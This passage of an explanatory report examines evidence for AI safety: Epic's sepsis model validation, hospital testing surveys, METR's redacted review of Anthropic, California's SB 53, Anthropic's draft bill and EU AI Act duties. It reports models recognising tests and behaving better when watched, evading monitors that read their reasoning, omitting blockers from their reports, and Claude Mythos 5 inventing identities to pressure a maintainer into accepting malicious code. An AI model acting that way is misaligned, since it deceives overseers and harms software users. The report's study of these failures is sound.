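| Sepsis cases left out because there was no early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Even a good model needs local testing, because someone has to choose the score that triggers an alert. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. At every site, most alerts were false. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but only a fifth of its alerts were correct, partly because sepsis was rarest there.

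The need for a blood count is an assumption of use. Epic advises that the model's scores are unreliable in the first hour unless the patient has had one. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no result. If these patients count as missed, the share of sepsis cases that the model caught at Michigan falls from 60% to about 42%. A hospital with a slow laboratory could buy the same model, train it properly and still catch a much smaller share of cases.

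All four health systems in the study had trained the model on their own records, so the results do not apply to a hospital that skips this step. Staff could also see the alerts, which might have led doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. That would make the model look more accurate than it was. The rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the new version arrived, which is some evidence against this, but all four systems had already been using alerts from the old version. Wong and colleagues did not study whether the model saved lives.

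As of August 2025, four years after the external validation, Epic reported that 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version and that more than 100 organisations still used the original. Some of those still using the original may have had good results of their own, since it did reasonably well in a few places. But published evidence of a serious weakness had not been enough to make everyone switch.

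### How many US hospitals run their own tests

In an annual survey, the American Hospital Association asks hospitals whether they evaluate their predictive models on their own data. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that 62.6% of hospitals with such models checked the accuracy of all or most of them in 2023, and 70.7% did so in 2024. The share that checked for bias, meaning worse results for some groups of patients, rose from 45% to 56.9%. In 2024, 58.1% monitored the models after introducing them.

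Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used the same 2024 survey but a somewhat different sample, and got 65.6% for accuracy and 52.9% for bias. The two studies' accuracy figures differ by more than half the apparent improvement over the year. The increase in bias checks is larger and so more likely to be real. Everson and colleagues also found that 46.7% of hospitals with predictive models did all three kinds of check on most of their models, while 32.6% did none.

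These answers depend on what each hospital calls an evaluation. A hospital that looked at a month of alerts and one that ran a study like Wong's could both answer yes. The figures also can't be compared with the 17.3% in England, because Oskrochi and colleagues counted formal safety cases for every kind of digital technology. An American hospital could test its models carefully without having anything like an English safety case.

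More worryingly, Huang and colleagues also found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. Such a large jump in one year may partly reflect who filled in the survey. But a hospital that does not know who built its model cannot request test results from the developer or report faults to it.

Bielick and colleagues cite a study of 2,425 US hospitals in which well-resourced health systems evaluated their models significantly more often than rural hospitals, hospitals in deprived areas and critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote. Small hospitals are also less likely to use predictive models at all. Huang and colleagues report that 65.0% of hospitals with fewer than 100 beds use them, compared with 94.4% of those with 400 or more.

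Even with enough money and staff, a small hospital may see too few cases to measure its model's performance precisely. Suppose it sees 50 sepsis cases in a year and its model catches 30 of them. Its best estimate of the catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%. MetroHealth had 1,850 cases and could narrow its estimate to between 58% and 62%. The small hospital would need several years to learn whether its model was much worse than MetroHealth's, and Epic might have replaced the model by then.

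Bielick and colleagues suggest that similar hospitals pool their data and that vendors supply ready-made tools for local tests. They also ask whether a hospital that cannot evaluate a system safely should use it at all. The question is reasonable for a sepsis model, but a strict rule could keep AI out of hospitals that are short of staff, where it could be particularly useful. Pooling seems better where the hospitals really are similar, though it would work less well if one had a much slower laboratory than the others.

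### Generative AI in US hospitals

Hospitals have taken up generative AI much faster than they took up predictive models. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI in 2025. Counting only software built into the electronic health record, use roughly doubled in a year, from 31.5% in 2024 to 61% in 2025.

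The most common application, used in 73% of hospitals, listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. A third of hospitals used AI to summarise patients' charts for handovers between nurses. Among hospitals with generative AI, 85% used tools from third parties and 61% used tools from the supplier of their health records. Many hospitals therefore depend on test results from several companies.

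Richwine and colleagues did not examine whether hospitals test these tools. A hospital cannot simply test them the way it tests predictive models. It can compare a sepsis score with what happened to the patient, but a draft note has no score, so someone has to check the note against the recording to see whether it left out an allergy or added a symptom the patient never mentioned.

Some hospitals adopted generative AI before they had experience with testing. Among hospitals with predictive models, Everson and colleagues found that 40.2% of those that did all three kinds of check already used generative AI in 2024, compared with 61.1% of those that did only one kind and 28.2% of those that did none. Hospitals that did all three were more likely to be planning to introduce it within a year. They may have been more cautious, but these figures do not adjust for other differences, such as which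 company supplied their health records system.

### The strike on a school in Minab

A hospital can choose to send its results back to the developer. Military secrecy can make this much harder, and a developer may not even learn whether anyone used its model in a particular operation.

In February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the US company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials blame the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November 2026. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence,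 Stale Imagery* (2026). The public evidence therefore does not establish whether Maven contributed to the school strike.

Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model, at the time. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, June 2026). His statement is not evidence that Claude had a role, and other people at Anthropic may have known more.

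If a developer does not know whether its model was involved, it cannot tell whether its tests missed something or whether it should warn other customers. To find out, Anthropic would need records of the requests Maven sent to Claude, Claude's responses and what the officers did with those responses. Only Palantir and the military could provide these records.

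## What frontier developers show to outside reviewers and regulators

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, hold records that nobody else can supply. They know what their unreleased models can do and how those models behaved in tests, while customers and most regulators see only what the companies publish. Some developers now let outside reviewers examine confidential evidence and report on it. A hospital can benefit from such a review, but it has to rely on the reviewer's judgement and on whatever the developer allowed the reviewer to publish.

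### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because a developer whose models help build their successors may have less time to test each new model.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team had about two and a half full-time staff and held about 15 interviews between 12 August and 29 October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data Anthropic provided, which included measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance, according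 to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR checked Anthropic's records, as a financial auditor would, and did not repeat the tests.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

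| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

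Some of these qualifications were missing when the estimate reached the news. The summary line of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) states that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. It does not mention that the estimate concerned well-specified tasks, or how uncertain it was.

### What Anthropic redacted

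METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the text, but METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

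The redacted evidence does not seem to have changed the headline figure much, since METR's overall range is close to the range from the published analyses. It probably mattered more for judging why the pace rose and whether anything will slow it, so readers have little way to check the 80%. Mowshowitz infers that METR had a stronger case than it could print. That may be true, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

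Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This reason deserves to be taken seriously, because if rapid progress is itself the danger, publishing the methods behind it would increase that danger. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that malicious actors could use some safety information, and presents deep access for a few reviewers as the alternative to full publication.

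Even trusted reviewers are a security risk. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later tried to reach internal data through a part of its system that it had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but treated both incidents as near-misses.

The redactions in METR's report on Anthropic also protect the company's commercial position, and an outsider cannot tell which motive explains a given deletion. The chair of the British House of Commons business committee asked Anthropic for the full report in November. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused for the company on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), in a letter with the same title, replied that day that reasons for not publishing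 material do not rule out showing it to a committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

Byrne is right about the stated reason, because showing the report to a committee that keeps it secret would not help Anthropic's competitors, though Anthropic could still worry about leaks. Aviation has a similar conflict, but there the FAA must be able to see whatever a software supplier keeps from its customers. Neither METR nor the committee has that power over Anthropic.

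Anthropic also controlled part of what METR could investigate. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged pressure not to criticise redactions, because it could lose future access by doing so.

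### The August risk report

METR could also compare what Anthropic wrote privately with what it told the public. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and considered that more likely too high than too low. It then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

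The public statement was true according to Anthropic's best estimate. But a reader would naturally take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean that the figure was still some way below 2, when the gap was far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy uses such a factor as a trigger. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's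 early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, thought that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra notes that earlier the same week, Anthropic had written in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended version of the filing, dated 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed in current ones.

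A small rounding decision can therefore affect whether a safety commitment applies. METR's correction came nearly four months after the date of the models it concerned, which is a long time if models improve as quickly as METR estimates.

### When a model recognises a test

Evidence can mislead even when the developer publishes all of it. A model may detect signs that it is being tested, such as an implausibly easy opportunity to cheat, and behave better than it would in ordinary use.

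Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 5% of real tasks but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the developer will measure a rate of 1%. If the next version recognises 95% of them, the measured rate will fall to 0.25%. The developer would report a fourfold improvement in the system card, even though the rate in real tasks would still be 5%.

OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra gives some reason for concern. According to the extracts in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the model showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising that OpenAI was evaluating it, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Neither finding establishes that the model behaves worse in use. A model can recognise a test and still act as it otherwise would, and the extracts give no rate of misbehaviour that deployers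 could adjust.

A British incident shows how hard such results are to interpret. During a test by AISI in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure the maintainer of a real software project into accepting malicious code, as Bot Mutiny recounts. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when AISI later replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, they attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. The newer models may be safer or just better at spotting a test. Both are probably true to some degree, and the attack rate alone cannot separate the two explanations.

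For the triage assistant, this is a bigger problem for tests of conduct than for tests of accuracy. Accuracy tests can use past patient records, which look much like the notes the assistant will see in use, while a staged opportunity to alter a record without permission is easier to recognise as a test. The hospital has an advantage over the developer here because it can examine what the assistant did with real patients. Given the finding about monitors, the hospital should check the assistant's actions, such as which records it changed, rather than rely only on its displayed reasoning.

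OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding product. A firm that builds a product on the same model doesn't automatically get those instructions, so it would need to write and test its own.

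### Safety cases and company frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out the dangers it will test for and what it will do if a model becomes too capable. At least a dozen companies had published one by the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, but the update called adoption of full safety cases limited.

The frameworks often lack substance. In December 2025, Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues scored twelve of them against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%. Most frameworks did not quantify acceptable risk or state how capable a model would have to be before the company paused development. The study graded only what companies wrote down, and they may do more or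 less than that. Some companies have since revised their frameworks, including Anthropic in July 2026.

Anthropic's risk reports are among the closest things to a published safety case, because each argues for a stated conclusion about risk. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion in a review published that May, but thought the evidence inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of how its staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion largely because of evidence that appeared later, including its own tests.

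Even if all 15 people in a survey say that a model cannot do their job, as many as 18% of similar staff could still disagree.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises AI researchers for adopting the safety case without methods that older industries developed alongside it, such as looking systematically for hazards and revising the argument throughout the system's life. METR's review contains an example of what can go wrong without these methods. METR objected that Anthropic's argument had considered only full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before then. Six months later, METR estimated that such a speed-up had happened.

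*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) partly answers this criticism, although it was not written to do so. Cotra argues that the science of losing control of AI is too young for auditors to verify safety claims as they would in other fields. Companies do not make standard claims, and there is no agreed way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A safety case about a model's intentions has no figure comparable to an engineer's estimate of how often a valve fails.

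This explains why a frontier safety case lacks reliable probabilities, but it doesn't excuse an incomplete list of hazards, because engineers can list hazards without knowing how probable they are. Cotra concludes that companies should publish the underlying evidence so that researchers can work out what the standards should be. That would be hard to reconcile with redactions as extensive as those in METR's assessment.

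### Companies that choose to be reviewed

METR's home page lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as participants in its pilot risk assessments. Alibaba is not listed, although its Qwen models made up almost a fifth of the popular open-weight models that Chae and colleagues studied. A software firm that builds on Qwen cannot assume that Alibaba's internal practices resemble those of the participants.

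Outside reviewers given access have found problems that the companies' own documents might not have revealed. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored the AI agents it used internally, and found weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. Companies that volunteer for review are probably more confident in their safety work than those that do not, so weaknesses at one of them are a reason to suspect similar ones elsewhere, though they do not show how common such weaknesses are.

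The amount a company redacts is a poor measure of its openness, because a company could avoid redactions by showing reviewers nothing secret. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it redacted nothing. It redacted far more from METR's later assessment, for which reviewers had also seen far more. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that redacted information was not important to its conclusions except where noted, so a review of several companies need not be heavily redacted.

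Anthropic has since promised METR access similar to an employee's, and is working with other evaluators. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed legislation that would require outside testing and place evaluators inside the leading companies. Companies could then no longer choose whether to take part, but the law would still have to settle who decides on redactions. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting METR's report at all, and suggests that Congress subpoena the rest.

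### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires some disclosures from developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

| What a large developer must provide | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| A framework for managing catastrophic risks, reviewed every year | The public |
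| A report on each new frontier model, with summaries of its risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement | The public |
| Summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | The Office of Emergency Services |

A developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The law does not require an outside audit, so a developer can comply by truthfully reporting that no outsider was involved.

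The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven others, is named after the idea behind California's law. Companies know the most about their models, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check it. Singer and colleagues consider the system for checking unfinished. They want California to strengthen its evaluation capacity, ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The state also has to decide how detailed the frameworks must be and which incident reports to examine first.

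These are sensible priorities, and they matter beyond California because New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches. One author has since joined Anthropic and another the Office of Emergency Services, while a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. The reports on internal use could be particularly valuable, since they cover models that the public has not seen. But if METR's estimate is right, AI now makes as much progress on well-specified tasks in three months as it used to make in six, so a quarterly summary may be out of date soon after it arrives.

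SB 53 offers much less to a hospital. Its definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. A triage assistant that underestimated emergencies one at a time across hundreds of hospitals would not meet that threshold. Even when a model causes an incident that the developer must report, the report goes to the state, which will anonymize its annual summary. A software firm that built a product on that model could therefore read the summary and not know that it described the firm's own supplier.

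## What the law requires before an AI system is used

California's law makes large developers disclose how they manage catastrophic risks, but they do not have to convince anyone that a model is safe before releasing it. By contrast, an airliner cannot carry passengers until its manufacturer has satisfied a regulator that it is safe, and the US applies similar rules to nuclear reactors and the riskiest medical devices. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to this for AI, because it will require the firm that sells the triage assistant to show that the product meets a list of requirements. However, these rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and the firm may not get all the evidence it needs from the model's developer.

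### Why the starting point matters

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose tests leave a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, and the law requires 90% confidence from whoever bears the burden. If the developer had to prove the model safe, it would fail, because it could be only 70% confident, and the model would stay off the market. If the government had to prove the model dangerous, it would also fail, because it could be only 30% confident, and the model would stay in use.

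If the law requires proof before use, patients have to wait for the triage assistant while the firm collects evidence, which harms them if the assistant would save lives. A small firm may also be unable to afford the work. But if a product can stay in use until someone shows that it is dangerous, that person needs evidence, most of which the developer usually holds. This is a good reason to put at least part of the burden of proof on the developer.

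### The bill that Anthropic circulated

A draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress would put the burden of proof on the government. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department could block a model only by petitioning a federal court. The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

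According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Calvin also thinks the draft would probably make court orders restricting a model harder to get than they are now, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

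Evaluators would register with the department, check the developers' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. A developer could pay its own evaluator, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The draft sets no standards or licensing for evaluators, unlike the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. If he is right, the court might have good reason not to defer to an evaluator, but the department might have no better evidence to offer.

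In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for giving the government legal authority, beyond current law, to block dangerous models. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, defended the draft as a way to do this. Cimino wants courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace or chemical dangers, but considers the power to halt a model substantial enough to need safeguards against abuse. Cimino also pointed out that the thresholds came from California law, agreed that the bar must not be too high for the power to be used, and promised to revise the wording on state laws.

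In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Cimino's reply and rejects the comparison with workplace dangers because a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it in court soon afterwards. A developer could still challenge an abusive order, but only after losing some business.

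Suppose blocking a model for a week costs its developer and users $100 million (an invented figure). If the disaster would cost $1 billion, the draft's threshold, a week's block is worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster that week is above 10%. A court that asked whether disaster was more likely than not would refuse the order even at a 40% chance. The stronger case is therefore for allowing a short block on modest evidence and requiring the government to prove more to extend it.

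Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's. But like California's law, the draft would do little about a triage assistant that harmed patients one at a time.

### The triage assistant under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. One of its annexes lists stand-alone uses that count as high-risk, including recruitment and the triage of emergency patients. The assistant is probably also a medical device, and AI in products like these can be high-risk under a separate rule. The Act calls the software firm the provider of the system and the hospital the deployer. (It uses "operator" for companies in the supply chain, so the nurse is not an operator in the Act's sense.)

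*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed most of the high-risk rules because of delays to the technical standards that would help companies comply and to the national bodies that would oversee compliance.

| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses on the Act's list | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
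| AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A firm whose product falls into both rows would be safest to plan for the earlier date.

According to the law firm Cooley, a company can keep selling a system it launched before the relevant date without meeting the new requirements, even to new customers, as long as the design stays materially unchanged. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A firm that launched its triage assistant in November 2027 could therefore sell the same version for years without complying. Replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change, which gives the firm a reason to keep an old model even when a safer one is available.

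The Act also requires less outside approval than aviation law does. For most stand-alone uses, the provider assesses its own product and signs a declaration that it complies. A regulator can ask for the evidence later but does not approve the product beforehand. If medical device law required an independent assessment body to examine the triage assistant, that body would also assess it against the AI Act. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where a product's existing safety rules give enough protection for the AI Act's requirements to be limited.

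A company may also decide that its system is not high-risk even though its use is on the list, for instance because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission proposed ending the requirement that such companies register their systems in a public database. According to Cooley, lawmakers kept the requirement, so outsiders can at least see who has claimed this exception.

### What the developer owes the software firm

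Article 53 of the Act covers the developer of a general-purpose model. It has applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. The developer must give companies that plan to build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act. Annex XII sets out the minimum:

- the tasks the model is for, the kinds of system it can go into, and the acceptable use policy
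- the release date, licence, architecture and number of parameters
- the format and maximum length of inputs and outputs
- the software, tools and instructions needed to integrate the model
- the type and origin of the data, and how the developer selected and prepared them.

The list includes no test results. A developer could complete every item without telling the triage firm how well its model performs on medical questions, let alone for very old patients. The general duty to explain the model's limitations goes further, but the Act also protects trade secrets, so how much a developer has to reveal is open to dispute.

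The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, adds detail for companies that choose to sign it. Its Model Documentation Form puts the documentation in one place and marks which entries are for regulators and which are for companies building on the model. Only regulators get figures such as the energy and computing power used in training. Signatories also promise to answer further questions from companies building on their models, normally within 14 days. This promise could be more useful to the triage firm than the form, because the firm can ask about its own use. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign still have to comply with Article 53 but can choose how.

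A developer that releases a model under an open-source licence and publishes its weights, architecture and basic information about its use does not have to supply the Annex XII documents, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The triage firm has no similar exemption. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts open-source systems in general but not high-risk ones. A firm that builds a high-risk system on a small open-source model must therefore prove as much as any other, without a right to the developer's documents under Article 53. It can, however, keep a fixed copy of the model and test it as often as it likes.

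### What the software firm has to prove

Before it sells the assistant, the firm must write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance (Article 11). This covers the product's purpose, any models from other companies and how the firm used or changed them, test methods, signed and dated test reports, accuracy for specific groups of people, and foreseeable risks. Smaller companies can use a simplified form, which independent assessors must accept. The Omnibus extended this option to firms with fewer than 750 staff and either annual turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

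The product's purpose is whatever the firm has claimed for it anywhere, including in advertisements. If the firm tested the assistant only on adults but its brochure shows a nurse using it on a child, the firm would struggle to argue that children were outside the intended use.

Article 13 requires the firm to give the hospital instructions for using the assistant. These must state its accuracy and the known circumstances that could reduce it, the inputs it needs, how to interpret its output, and how staff should supervise it. Where appropriate, they must also cover its performance for particular groups. The firm would therefore have to explain that the assistant needs a blood pressure reading and what "88% confident" means. Good instructions would serve much of the purpose of a safety contract, although they might not reach the staff who use the assistant.

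Comparing these duties with Annex XII shows where the firm may be short of evidence.

| What the firm must show | What the developer must supply at minimum |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, including for specific groups | No test results |
| Suitable data for developing and testing the system | Type and origin of the model's data, and how the developer prepared them |
| Resistance to errors and cyberattacks | No evidence on either |
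| Control over changes during the product's life | Up-to-date documents, but no advance notice of changes |

The firm can fill some of these gaps itself. It can measure accuracy by running the assistant on patient records, which it would have to do anyway. But it cannot tell whether those records were in the model's training data, or whether the developer saw a dangerous mistake in tests and left it out of the documents.

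In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) examined the same problem for software that screens job applicants. Working with a bank, they turned the Act's requirements into questions a company can use to collect its evidence. Their example is a system that uses another company's language model to read CVs, score the applicants and draw up a shortlist for a recruiter. The company that sells such a system is responsible for its compliance but depends on the model's developer for technical information before launch and while the system is in use.

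A closed model's developer may keep that information secret. An open model helps only partly, because a company can have all its weights and still not be able to work out why one applicant scored higher than another. Punzi and colleagues argue that an employer that does not understand the system cannot supervise it properly, which ultimately affects the applicants. Their example is simplified, and they leave quantitative evaluation to future work, so the study is better evidence of where information is missing than of how often developers withhold it.

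As amended, Article 25 requires the firm and any company that supplies it with an AI model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and assistance that the firm needs to comply. The exception for free, open-source components does not cover general-purpose models, so in theory the developer of a free general-purpose model needs a written agreement with every firm that puts it in a high-risk product, even though the developer may not know who has downloaded it.

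### When a hospital becomes the provider

A hospital or another company takes over the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system
- changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the purpose the provider assessed. A hospital that retrained the triage assistant on its own records could therefore become the provider and have to prove everything the software firm had proved. The firm could prevent this by planning for local training from the start and assessing how much the results might vary. Such planning would suit a product like the second version of Epic's sepsis model, which hospitals can train on their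 own patients' data.

A hospital that uses an ordinary chatbot to triage patients changes the chatbot's purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The amended Article 25, set out in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), then requires the chatbot's maker to give the hospital, where relevant, technical documentation, an account of known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The maker is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn the chatbot into a high-risk system.

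That exception is fair to a company that never intended its chatbot for medicine. But it also gives developers a reason to add a disclaimer, and some already paste the same one into every model card. A hospital that finds such a disclaimer in the terms of use should expect to have to collect the evidence alone, which few hospitals could do.

Changing a model does not automatically make the software firm responsible for the model as well as for its own product. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, the firm becomes responsible for the model only if the change uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning a large model on a few thousand examples would use far less. Yet in the study by Wang and colleagues, harmless training on that scale made some models noticeably more likely to comply with harmful requests. Computing power is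 a poor guide to how much a change affects safety, so the firm's duty to test the finished assistant matters more here than the rule about models.

### What the hospital has to do

Under Article 26, the hospital must follow the instructions for use and assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority to supervise the assistant. If the hospital controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and representative enough for the intended purpose. It must monitor the assistant and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think that following the instructions creates a risk, it must stop using the assistant. Public hospitals must also assess how a high-risk system on the stand-alone list would affect fundamental rights before they first use it.

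Article 26 does not require a hospital to test the assistant on its own patients before using it. England's standards are stricter because they require a local safety case. Experience with Epic's first sepsis model suggests that the English approach is better on this point, because a hospital could have followed all the instructions for that model and still not known that it performed much worse at that hospital than in Epic's tests.

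The Omnibus also softened the rule on training. Hospitals and companies previously had to ensure, as far as possible, that their staff understood AI well enough. They must now take measures to support that understanding, but do not have to guarantee any particular level. If a nurse had learned only how to log in, there would still be reason to doubt that the hospital had complied.

The Act does more to send evidence back to developers. A hospital that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. One death or one case of serious harm to a person's health is enough to trigger this duty, a much lower threshold than California's. The triage firm could then get the reports it needs from many hospitals to spot a pattern, provided staff recognise that the assistant contributed. If a nurse accepts a wrong rating and the patient dies hours later on another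 ward, staff may not connect the death to the rating.

### Contracts and purchasing rules

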